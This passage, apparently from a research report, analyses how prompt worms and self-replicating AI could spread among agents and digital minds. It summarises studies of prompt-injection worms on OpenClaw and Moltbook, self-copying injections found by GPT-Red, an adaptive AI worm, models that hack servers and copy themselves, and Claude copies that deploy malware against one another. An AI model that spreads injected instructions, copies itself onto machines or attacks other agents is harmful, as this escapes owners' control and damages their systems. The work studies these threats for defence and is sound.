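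Copies of a digital mind would probably depend on an update channel, because whoever maintains the template would want to correct its faults and pass the corrections on to every copy. An attacker who altered the template or the corrections could reach copies that had never exchanged messages with each other, without having to persuade or infect any of them.

### Why large worms have been rare

Large worms used to be common. In their 2026 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti use a list of 17 major worms released between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen of them appeared by 2004, and many of those were probably the work of individual hackers with modest skills. The only ones released after 2008 were WannaCry and NotPetya, both by states.

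Part of the explanation is that updates improved. In 2004 Microsoft made Windows XP install patches by default, and the share of users with up-to-date machines rose from 5% to 90%. Email filters also began to block most of the messages that many early worms needed. Software updates made the older kind of worm much harder to spread, although NotPetya later entered Ukrainian firms through the same kind of channel.

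Halstead and Righetti conclude that the main obstacle for worms today is the need for what they call an elite exploit. This is an attack program that requires no action by the victim, runs the attacker's code remotely, gains administrator privileges or higher, and works on more than 10 million machines. Slammer's exploit did not qualify because too few machines ran the software it attacked.

EternalBlue met all four conditions, and reportedly took the National Security Agency's analysts almost a year to develop. The rest of a worm is much easier to obtain. A program that encrypts a victim's files, for example, sells for about $1,000. Both of the 2017 attacks came within three months of the Shadow Brokers' leak of EternalBlue, which also supports the conclusion that the exploit is the hardest part to obtain.

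There is some evidence that the other steps are hard too. Anyone could download EternalBlue, and thousands of hackers might have liked to use it, but North Korea and Russia built the major worms. Even North Korea's worm had serious errors in its code. Both countries may also have already had elite exploits that they were saving for espionage, in which case the leak gave them others they were willing to lose. Halstead and Righetti consider both objections but still think that developing the exploit is by far the hardest step.

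AI could remove this obstacle. Halstead and Righetti imagined an AI that anyone can download without safeguards and that lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. They asked security experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Compared with estimates without such AI, the median rose about 3.5-fold among experts, to 41%, and threefold among superforecasters, to 15%.

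Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the first round of the survey, in July and August 2025. Only four of the experts answered the second round, around the turn of the year. Halstead and Righetti chose the experts partly because they were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. The scenario was hypothetical, so nobody could check the answers against events.

Some of the answers also look too high. The median expert expected worms to cause about $15 billion of damage in 2026 even without better AI, and the median superforecaster expected about $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti's own estimate, based on past attacks, is about $1 billion a year, and they call the survey's figures implausible. The relative increase is probably more reliable than the totals, since a respondent who was too pessimistic about worms in general would have overestimated the damage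 both with and without better AI.

The respondents appear to have underestimated how fast AI would advance. According to the report's summary, the median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. A later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits from a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two from the same flaws in several hundred attempts.

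Mythos also wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently announced flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Attackers can learn from a patch where the flaw was, and Halstead and Righetti think it now takes between two weeks and three months for 90% of users to install one. WannaCry and NotPetya struck machines whose owners had not yet installed a patch. If AI cuts the time to write an exploit from weeks to minutes, attackers can use almost all of the time between a patch's release and its installation.

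None of the exploits Halstead and Righetti examined met all four of their conditions. One gave complete control of a machine without any action by the victim, but it worked only on FreeBSD, an operating system that few servers use. Halstead and Righetti still could not rule out that a freely available model as capable as Mythos would reach the level in their scenario.

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws before they release software, and to write patches faster. Halstead and Righetti expect attackers to benefit first, for up to about three months after a more capable model appears, because AI does less to speed up installing patches. They don't predict who gains in the long run. Security software has also improved since 2017 and may detect a machine that suddenly starts contacting hundreds of others.

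The estimates cover only worms that cannot rewrite themselves after release. A worm containing an AI model could look for a new flaw in any machine that lacked the one it had been exploiting, so differences between machines would give less protection than they did in 2017.

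## How a malicious message spreads among copies of one AI model

Slammer and WannaCry exploited flaws in ordinary programs. An attacker can also reach an AI agent through what it reads. The agent receives both instructions and information as text or images, and it can mistake one for the other. Security researchers call a message that exploits this a prompt injection. A prompt worm is a prompt injection that also makes the agent pass it on. A firewall gives little protection, since the agent usually has to read messages to do its job.

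### A million agents paired at random

In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated populations of up to a million agents that all ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that accepts images as well as text. Each agent had its own name and personality, a record of its last three exchanges and an album of up to ten pictures. In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random, with one as asker and the other as answerer. The asker chose a picture from its album and asked its partner a question about it. The answerer replied and kept a copy of the picture.

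The attack was a single picture. An agent with this picture in its album tended to choose it over the others, so its partner received it too. Both agents produced a harmful sentence that the researchers had picked in advance. Only the agent asking the question could pass the picture on.

With 256 agents and the picture in one album, 14% of the agents produced the sentence in round 8, 91% in round 16 and 99% in round 24. An attacker who had to infect agents one per round would have reached only 32 after 32 rounds. Gu and colleagues also tried ordinary prompt injections, both as plain text and as writing inside a picture, but these infected no agents.

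### The threshold and the effect of population size

Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the picture. An asker that carries it passes it to an uninfected partner with probability β, and a carrier loses it with probability γ per round. Gu and colleagues describe the spread with the equation

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*.

The first term is the logistic growth of a randomly scanning worm, halved because an agent carrying the malicious picture asks the questions in only half of its rounds. The second term is recovery, which happens when newer pictures push the malicious one out of an agent's album.

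While few agents carry the picture, the number of carriers grows at the rate β/2 − γ, so the picture spreads only if β is greater than 2γ. The share of carriers then levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. If β is 2γ or less, the picture eventually disappears. This threshold is equivalent to R0 = 1, because early on each carrier infects β/2 others per round for an average of 1/γ rounds, which makes R0 equal to β/(2γ). With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, R0 is 4 and the share of carriers levels off at three quarters.

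The equation also gives the time *T* that the picture needs to spread from one agent to a chosen share of *N* agents:

*T* = 2/(β − 2γ) × (ln *N* + a constant),

where the constant depends on the two rates and the chosen share, but not on *N*. If transmission never fails and no agent recovers (β = 1, γ = 0), the constant for reaching half of the agents is zero. The picture then needs 2 ln *N* rounds, which is about 28 for a million agents and 41 for a billion. Making the population a thousand times larger adds only about 14 rounds.

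These times are slightly too short. The equation treats growth as continuous, so the number of carriers at first multiplies by about 1.65 per round. In the simulation it can multiply by at most 1.5 on average, because half of the carriers are answerers. In whole rounds, the picture takes about 34 rounds to reach half of a population of one million agents. For a billion agents it takes 17 more rounds, rather than the 14 more that the equation gives. The time still grows with the logarithm of the population.

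The difference matters for the best-known result in *Agent Smith*, that the picture infected nearly all of a million agents after 27 to 31 rounds. The introduction describes this run as starting from one randomly chosen agent, but according to the section on the experiment, the researchers put the picture in 1,024 albums at the start to save computing time. Even if every transmission had succeeded, a picture starting in one album would on average have reached no more than about a third of the agents by round 31. Starting in 1,024 albums, it would have reached 99% in about 24 rounds, so the published result fits the larger start with some failed transmissions. Starting from one agent would have added at least 17 rounds.

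The runs with 256 agents did start from one album, and they match the theory closely. If transmission is perfect and we count agents reached during the round itself, as Gu and colleagues do, the share of agents reached in the whole-round calculation is 14% in round 8 and 90% in round 16.

### What slowed the picture down

Gu and colleagues tried smaller albums, so that agents would lose the malicious picture sooner. An agent receives a new picture about every second round, so an album that holds two pictures should lose the malicious one after about four rounds. That makes γ roughly 0.25, and the equation predicts that at most half of the agents will be infected at any time. In the experiment, however, the share of infected agents still passed 90%, after about 23 rounds compared with 18 for an album of ten.

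The equation probably fails here because γ isn't constant. When most agents are infected, most new pictures an agent receives are copies of the malicious one, so forgetting one copy no longer cures the agent. A defence that can prevent an outbreak might therefore be too weak to end one that is already large.

More varied conversations slowed the spread slightly, to 81% of agents in round 16 instead of 91%. In a few runs with a less heavily altered picture, agents kept passing the picture on but stopped producing the exact harmful sentence as their conversations changed, so a search for that sentence alone would have missed most of the agents that carried the picture.

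Using two models didn't stop the attack either. In one experiment, half of the agents ran on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, and the researchers designed the picture to work on both. It infected almost all the agents of each kind. Diversity protects a population only if some members resist the attack.

The experiment leaves out most of what could slow an outbreak among real agents. In every round, each agent talks with a partner drawn at random from the entire population. No human reads the conversations, and no software checks the pictures. The result shows how fast a message can spread under these conditions, but not how often real agents operate under them.

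### A worm in working agent software

OpenClaw is a free program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer, where the agent can keep notes, use other programs and exchange messages on dozens of services. More than 40,000 copies were active in April 2026. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt worm on unmodified OpenClaw agents in an isolated network.

The researchers infected the first agent themselves and then let it interact with a second one without human help. The infected agent could make up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight turns of conversation. A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the worm's instructions in its own configuration file, carried them out after a restart and sent them on. The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, and success rates varied widely between models.

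| Model | Success at first attempt | Success within three attempts | Projected new infections per cycle, with five contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 2.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 2.0 |

The first two percentage columns are measurements, and they show that refusing a malicious message once gives limited protection if the sender can try again. The last column is the final success rate multiplied by an assumed five contacts.

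An agent can also spread the worm without running its harmful command. Kimi-K2.5 often refused to run the command but passed the worm on in 55% of trials. When Zhang and colleagues blocked such commands on four of the models, no agent ran them, but the worm still spread in 70% of trials. In a separate set of 90 trials, every infected agent still had the worm's instructions after five restarts.

To see how far the worm could travel, the researchers ran 90 chains in which each infected agent met one new agent, for up to five hops. They compared three routes, in which the infected agent sent its victim to a web page, recommended an add-on program, or wrote out the whole message itself.

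| Route | Success per hop | Average length of chain (maximum 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 86% | 4.1 hops |
| Add-on program | 96% | 4.8 hops |
| Direct message | 74% | 3.0 hops |

On the first two routes, every victim fetches the same original file, so the worm arrives unchanged. When agents pass the worm on in direct messages, each writes its own version, so the wording changes. Zhang and colleagues found that the instructions became vaguer with each hop and sounded less like orders from someone in authority. These changes weakened this worm, but competition among many versions might also produce one that spreads better.

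These chains may be longer than they would be with most other models, because Zhang and colleagues used Minimax-M2.5, the model that complied most often, except where they name another. They expect the worm to spread more slowly outside their test network, because real channels also contain other messages and people who might notice a strange request.

OpenClaw has a setting that confines an agent's actions to a temporary container. The worm infected no agents when this setting was on. The researchers checked 82 readable configuration files that people had published on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none included the setting. Owners who publish their settings may not be typical, but the result suggests that few agents had this protection.

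### From a chain to an outbreak

A malicious message passed along a chain of agents stops at the first failure, but if each infected agent contacts several others, the spread ends only if every branch fails. In trials, direct messages infected Kimi-K2.5 31% of the time. At that rate, a message would travel less than half a hop on average along a chain of such agents. But an infected agent that contacted five others would infect about 1.6 of them on average, enough for an outbreak to grow.

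Zhang and colleagues used this reasoning to project how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each agent contacts five others per cycle, that owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, and that cleaned agents can be reinfected. Infection then settles at 95% to 97% of the population, depending on the model. If owners clean half of the infected agents per cycle, it still settles at 37% to 58%.

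The paper gives two times for the worm to saturate the population in the fastest case, about five cycles in one passage and seven or eight in another. The longer time fits the paper's assumptions better. If each infected agent infects 4.2 others per cycle, the number infected multiplies by 5.2 each cycle, so one infected agent becomes about 3,800 after five cycles, less than a tenth of the population.

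In an outbreak on this scale, the message would also reach some agents six or more hops from the first, and no chain in the tests went beyond five. The extra hops matter little if the worm directs every victim to the same file. But if agents rewrite the worm at each hop, its success rate could fall well below the figure in the projection before it reaches most of the population.

The number of contacts each agent has matters as much as the success rate. In the projection, if owners clean half of the infected agents per cycle, the worm dies out when each agent has one contact but persists when each has two. Zhang and colleagues varied this number only in the projection, which assumes that any agent can meet any other, and not in the experiments with real agents.

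A worm would spread much faster if each agent contacted five strangers a day than if it contacted the same five colleagues. Suppose that the 40,000 agents sat on a grid of 200 by 200 and each communicated only with its four neighbours. Even a worm that never failed would take about 200 cycles to get from the centre to the corners, compared with seven or eight in the projection. The paper doesn't give the length of a cycle, so these figures can't be converted to hours.

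### Different software and scheduled check-ins

Using several kinds of agent software may only partly protect a population from a worm. Zhang and colleagues had to adapt their worm before it worked on Hermes Agent, a separate program that scans add-ons for dangerous commands. The adapted version succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same route and model.

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) built a worm that needed no such adaptation. They tested it on three agent programs, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. After the first message, the worm spread without human help through a chain of three agents in each program, and through another chain that crossed from one program to another over a shared messaging channel.

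The worm relied on scheduled check-ins, when an agent reads its notes and decides whether there is work to do. An infected agent found the worm in its notes and sent it to the shared channel, where the next agent read it and saved it. When messaging was switched off, the worm stayed in one agent. When the agent could send messages but not write files, the worm still spread but didn't persist in the agent's notes.

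This experiment shows that different programs can form a single population if their agents read the same channel. It is much weaker evidence of how likely an outbreak is. Zha and Wang report that agents on two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but don't give the number of trials. They infer that a whole network could be compromised within minutes if its agents check in often enough, but they report no measured times. If the agents check in every half hour, a chain of three could take up to an hour and a half.

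### How many readers a message needs

On a shared channel, one infected agent can reach many others with a single message. If each reader has the same probability of infection, R0 is roughly that probability multiplied by the number of readers. The table shows how many readers an outbreak would need at several infection probabilities.

| Chance that a reader catches the worm | Approximate number of readers needed for R0 to reach 1 |
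|---|---|
| 63%, the average in AgentWorm | 2 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 3% | 33 |
| 0.05% | 2,000 |

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* makes a similar calculation from published tests of prompt injection. It finds that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel with ten readers, even if every reader ran on the most resistant leading model in those tests.

Other tests suggest that some newer models are harder to infect. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models so that they could learn to resist. One type of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On several tests that hid the attack in web pages or programming tools, the newer model resisted more than 97% of the time. It failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

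An attack success rate of 0.05% would protect a group of different minds better than a group of copies. The rate is an average over many attempts with different messages, so it could mean that every message has a one in 2,000 chance of working on any given agent, or that one message in 2,000 works nearly every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds that message can send it to all the copies. OpenAI also measured the rate against GPT-Red, the attacker that had helped to train the model, and another attacker might find something GPT-Red missed.

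GPT-Red also found messages that make a model copy them. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the discovery on 27 June 2026 and published it on 25 September, in a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". The examples with email and files used agents running on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and the example with Slack, a workplace messaging service, used an agent running on GPT-5.5.

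CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese report on the same post, describes the simplest case. A user asked an assistant to answer an email and arrange a session with a personal trainer. Hidden instructions in the email made the assistant reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, so the reply also carried the instructions. In another case, the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file.

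Cross notes that in each of OpenAI's examples, one agent reproduces the message, but no second agent reads the copy and does the same. The success rate of the copying step is therefore not enough to calculate R0, which also depends on how many recipients use an agent to read their mail and how many of those agents obey. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and said it published the finding because the type of attack was new. It now includes self-copying among the attacks it uses to train future models.

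### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social site that attracted wide attention in early 2026, was the closest thing to a large shared channel for agents outside the laboratory. AI agents, many of them running OpenClaw, post, comment and vote there, while people mostly watch. In *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, the security company Zenity Labs tested whether posts on the site could make agents act.

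Moltbook's instructions encourage each agent to check in every 30 minutes. At each check-in, the agent looks at the 15 newest posts in its feed and at a list of popular ones. A post can cross the world in a fraction of a second, but on average about 15 minutes then pass before a given agent checks in.

Many posts disappeared from view before most agents could see them. Automated cryptocurrency ads filled the main forum, and Zenity Labs found that a normal post stayed among the 15 newest for less than a minute, though elsewhere it reports five to ten minutes. An agent that checks every half hour has about a 3% chance of seeing a post that stays visible for one minute, and a 17% to 33% chance of seeing one that stays visible for five to ten. The ads unintentionally slowed the spread of malicious posts, much as the Slammer worm's own traffic slowed the worm.

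The site's rules would also slow a worm. New accounts could post once every two hours, and accounts more than a day old could post every 30 minutes. Moltbook suspended accounts that posted the same text twice. If each infected agent posted every half hour and each post infected one new agent, the number infected would double every 30 minutes, hundreds of times more slowly than Slammer. At that rate, the worm could still reach a thousand agents in five hours.

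Moltbook's separate communities did little to keep agents from reading the same posts, because nearly all the activity was in one forum. New agents joined the same few large forums by default. Those forums had more than 100,000 subscribers each, while most of the others had between a handful and about 1,300.

Zenity Labs published posts inviting agents to visit a harmless web page, and used several accounts to get around posting limits. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries, including 468 in the United States. As with WannaCry, the number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims. Zenity Labs concludes that it saw hundreds of active agents, far fewer than the site's publicity suggested.

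The test shows that a message can get many agents around the world to do something their owners didn't ask for. But opening a link is a much smaller step than rewriting one's own instructions. In Zenity Labs' private trials, agents largely ignored posts that looked like simple prompt injections. The company sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in showing that they are vulnerable.

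The campaign itself also wasn't a worm, since the company's own accounts published the posts. As with the CrowdStrike update, a shared source can do great damage without anything spreading between victims. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, three models each sold everything they held after seeing a fake headline. When the researchers put 400 agents that behaved this way into a simulated market, the headline caused a crash in every run.

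Some Moltbook agents republished variations of Zenity Labs' posts, which is the closest any of these studies comes to observing a prompt worm in public. Zenity Labs doesn't say how many agents did so, or whether other agents then repeated those variations, so the episode gives no estimate of R0. None of the studies documents a large outbreak among agents in everyday use. The longest chains researchers measured had five hops, and the outbreaks among thousands or millions of agents were all simulated or calculated.

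## How data size, thinking speed and light delay would set the pace

Slammer needed about 14 seconds to find and infect a new machine, while a post on Moltbook had to wait about 15 minutes for a given agent to check in. Nobody has measured this time for digital minds, but we can estimate its parts separately. The time *T* that an infected copy needs to infect another is roughly

*T* = *d* + *s*/*b* + *w*.

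The network delay, *d*, is the time a signal takes to reach the victim. Sending the data takes *s*/*b*, where *s* is its size in bits and *b* is the bandwidth. The time needed to overcome the target, *w*, covers everything else, such as finding a way in, waiting for the victim to read a message, or starting a new program. The formula leaves out the search for victims because copies that work together would probably know each other's addresses.

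If each infected copy infects one new copy every *T* seconds, *T* is also the doubling time early in the outbreak. *T* includes the time needed to transfer the data, the time the minds spend thinking, and the light delay. Usually one of these is much longer than the other two, so an attacker gains very little by shortening the other two.

### From a short message to a whole mind

The table shows how long different amounts of data take to send. A byte is eight bits, so a 500-gigabyte model is 4,000 gigabits.

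| What the attacker sends | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message as long as Slammer's packet | 404 bytes | 3 microseconds | 0.03 microseconds |
| A long document | 50 kilobytes | 0.4 milliseconds | 4 microseconds |
| A large AI model | 500 gigabytes | 4,000 seconds (67 minutes) | 40 seconds |
| An emulated brain, at one byte per synapse | 100 terabytes | 9 days | 2.2 hours |

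The last row is only a guess. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, but nobody knows how much data an emulation would need for each.

An attack that persuades a copy can be as short as a message, but one that replaces the copy may have to send the whole model. A 500-gigabyte model is over a billion times the size of Slammer's packet. If the attacker sends a model that size each time, the 30 doublings needed to reach a billion copies take 33 hours at 1 gigabit a second and 20 minutes at 100 gigabits a second. If the attacker instead sends a message that each victim takes five seconds to read and obey, the doublings take about two and a half minutes at either speed.

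Copies may also have to share a connection. If a data centre has a single 100-gigabit-per-second link to the outside, sending a 500-gigabyte model to 1,000 copies elsewhere takes about 11 hours. The same link can carry a 404-byte message to all of them in 32 microseconds.

Replacing a copy could take much less data if attacker and victim come from the same template. The victim's machine already holds the model, so the attacker needs to send only what differs, such as new instructions, false memories or a small change to the model itself. If the changes come to 1% of a 500-gigabyte file, sending them takes 40 seconds at 1 gigabit a second.

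Size also affects how quickly somebody could steal a mind, a danger the economist Robin Hanson discusses in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a future economy of emulated brains, or "ems". A larger file would take longer to steal, perhaps a week instead of an hour. But with one stolen copy, an attacker could perfect an attack on the whole copy clan in private, as Bostrom and Shulman warn. That attack could be a short message, so the size of the mind's file would not slow it down.

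### The Toronto worm

For a worm that must plan a new attack for every victim, *w* can be by far the longest part. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of such a worm at the University of Toronto, in a sealed virtual network of 33 machines that included servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm used a freely available AI model that runs on a single GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. It looked for weaknesses on each machine and planned a separate attack for each. Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days, without human help.

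On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and started a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain in a run averaged 5.1 generations, with a maximum of seven. (The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to be a share of the 31.3 weaknesses that the worm correctly identified on average.)

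The worm took about five days to reach half the network. The number of infected machines rose in a roughly straight line at first, by about three a day, and then more slowly. That works out to about four doublings, or an average of one every 30 hours, though the number didn't really double at a steady rate. The worm may have infected the easy machines first, leaving harder ones for its growing number of copies. The copies also shared a fixed pool of processors, so a larger outbreak had no more computing power.

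In answers published with the paper, Guan and colleagues explain that the worm was slower than ordinary worms because each target required hundreds of calls to the AI model. Only 44% of attempts to gain control succeeded, and most failures came from errors in the code the model wrote. When one copy failed to take control of a machine, another could try later with a different plan.

The conditions favoured the worm. The researchers had planted at least one weakness on every machine and installed no antivirus or firewall software. The network was flat, with no internal barriers, which they call a worst case. Because the worm had the pool of processors, it didn't need to set up its own AI model on captured machines. In a separate test, it succeeded at that step in 69% of 32 attempts. On the other hand, the researchers used a 2025 model and deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

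Variety among machines protected this network less against this worm than it would have against an older one. The researchers also tried the worm on three machines with weaknesses that became public only after the model's training ended. When given the published information about those weaknesses, the worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The worm on the Toronto network had to study each machine because the machines differed. Against copies of one template, such a worm could spend days working out how to overcome the first and then reuse the method on the rest. After that first success, *w* might fall from days to seconds, unless the copies' private memories made them respond differently.

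The worm also reached machines that could not hold its AI model. On a machine without a suitable chip, it installed only its own program, which used a model running elsewhere. An attack on digital minds could likewise spread through small devices without moving a mind to each one.

In an actual attack, the worm would run its model on its victims' processors. Eckersley and Sandberg thought in 2014 that the danger of brain emulation would depend largely on how easily processor time can be stolen. They wrote that emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to processor time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal. They also thought that developing the technology openly would make it safer if people can keep the computers secure, but possibly more dangerous if they can't.

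### Models that copy themselves

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading AI models on the separate skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power and setting up a new copy. They found no credible threat of self-replication at the time, but the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly.

A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies the dangers of AI, tested the whole process in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They instructed AI agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions. The paper's success rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. The last column counts those refusals as failures.

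| Model directing the attack | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Only the Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own files, so they copied the larger Qwen model instead. Their results show how well they could break in and install a model, but not that they could escape.

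Refusals are weak protection in a model that anyone can download, because users can retrain it not to refuse. For an attacker who does this, the middle column is the better guide. The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months, and newer models would probably do better.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. The larger Qwen model's files total about 119 gigabytes, which would take 16 minutes to send at 1 gigabit a second and ten seconds at 100 gigabits a second. So on a fast connection, most of the time would go into breaking in and getting the model to run.

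In one run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States, then to one in Finland and then to one in India. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, averaging about 54 minutes each. A signal can cover the whole route in a fraction of a second, so the worm would hardly have been faster if all four machines had been in one room.

That run shows that a chain can work, but not how often it does. In laboratory tests with the larger Qwen model, excluding refusals, the success rate fell from 19% at the first hop to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The later targets had different flaws, so the fall may not mean that the copies were getting worse. At a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 17 suitable targets on average to produce one new copy, and at 33% it would need three.

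Suitable targets would be rare on today's internet. Each test server had a single, easily exploited flaw, no defences, login details that an intruder could find, and chips powerful enough to run the model, and the agent knew which server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding servers both vulnerable and powerful enough would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Part of this obstacle would disappear among digital minds, because every copy already runs on hardware that can run a mind.

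### Small models on household devices

A smaller model can run on more machines. The Anthropic report *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) concludes that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes.

Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) could already complete many of the steps separately, but made mistakes when combining them. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. In simplified tests, only GLM-5.2, a larger model that anyone can download, and stronger models completed the entire process. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

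*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two of the tests. In one, the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it slowly. In the other, they placed a worm on one machine in a simulated network of eight. With GLM-5.2, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

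Small models also did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Their success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later generations. In the AgentWorm experiments, by contrast, a malicious message became vaguer as agents rewrote it. If an attack's copies leave good notes, the attack could speed up as it spreads, because later copies would spend less time on problems that earlier ones solved.

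Zhou and Freeman expect the number of devices infected by a worm of this kind to double in days rather than minutes. That is slow for software, but at one doubling every three days, one infection would grow to a million in two months. They think the worm would be hard to stop because it would have no central point to shut off.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". According to Nolan, he objected that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the instructions told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These are good reasons not to treat the eight-machine test as evidence that AI can break into household devices. It tested whether a model could install and run copies of itself once it had access. The claim about small models is a forecast, since no small model completed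 the process.

### Are large models too slow and conspicuous to move?

Some experts doubt that a leading AI model could spread like a worm. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins says that copying a full language model is very different from copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to replicate itself.

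The numbers support Watkins's claim for the ordinary internet. According to Nolan, some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model that size would take about 11 hours to send at 1 gigabit a second, and very few machines could run it.

Large models are also easier to notice. Air and colleagues list several signs that could reveal one, including large file transfers, unusual GPU activity and new programs that run AI models. They add that detection is harder in practice, because AI companies move large models and start such programs every day. They also cite a 2024 report in which the median organisation took ten days to detect an intrusion. If every copy of the worm made another each hour, ten days would allow 240 doublings, so the worm would run out of suitable machines long before a typical victim noticed it.

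The objection is even weaker in a data centre built for digital minds, where fast connections and suitable chips would be everywhere and the owners might routinely move whole minds between machines. At 100 gigabits a second, even the 5-terabyte file would take less than seven minutes to transfer. The objection also doesn't apply to an attack that only has to send a message.

### When ten minutes last a week

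A digital mind could think faster than a human if its computer were fast enough. To a mind running 1,000 times faster, ten minutes would seem to last about seven days. Hanson expects a typical em to run at around this speed. Slammer took three minutes to reach its peak, which would seem like about two days to a defender running at this speed.

The extra time is less useful if the attackers run equally fast, as they would if they were copies of the same template on the same hardware. Copies don't always cooperate. In an experiment described in SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model a shared programming task with competing objectives, and the copies deployed self-replicating malware against one another.

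Suppose that, at human speed, an attacker has to think for one hour to overcome each victim and the defenders have to think for 20 hours to find a cure. The table shows how many times the number of infected copies could double before the defenders find the cure, first if the attack takes only thinking time and then if the attacker also has to send a 500-gigabyte model at 100 gigabits a second.

| Attackers' speed | Defenders' speed | Doublings, thinking time only | Doublings, with a 40-second transfer |
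|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 20 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 times human | 1,000 times human | 20 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 times human | Human | 20,000 | 1,650 |
| Human | 1,000 times human | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Twenty doublings turn one infected copy into about a million. If thinking is all that takes time, the number of doublings is the same whether attackers and defenders both run at human speed or both run 1,000 times faster. Running faster ends the outbreak sooner but doesn't help the defenders.

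The 40-second transfer changes the result because thinking faster doesn't shorten it. If both sides run at human speed, the transfer adds almost nothing to the hour the attacker already needs. If both run 1,000 times faster, the attacker thinks for 3.6 seconds and then waits 40 seconds for the data to arrive. The defenders find the cure after 72 seconds, when only about three copies are infected.

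Defenders lose this advantage if they in turn have to wait for something slow. Suppose that a human has to approve the cure and takes ten minutes. By then the attack has had time to infect more than 40,000 copies. Restarting machines or replacing hardware could cause similar delays. (These figures also leave out the time it takes to deliver the cure.)

A difference in speed between attackers and defenders matters far more than the speed they have in common. Defenders at human speed have no chance against the fast attacker in the third row. If only the defenders are fast, they find the cure before the attack spreads beyond its first victim.

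Bostrom and Shulman argue that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property happened as often as they have in the past, but on a digital timescale, a human living alongside faster minds would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. If those minds ran at 1,000 times human speed, an 80-year human life would span 80,000 years of digital history. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace.

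Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that brain emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because processors would still be slower and its effects would be more gradual. Slow processors would give humans more time to respond to an attack among emulations. They would help emulated defenders against emulated attackers only by making it harder for one side to run much faster than the other.

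### What distance still does

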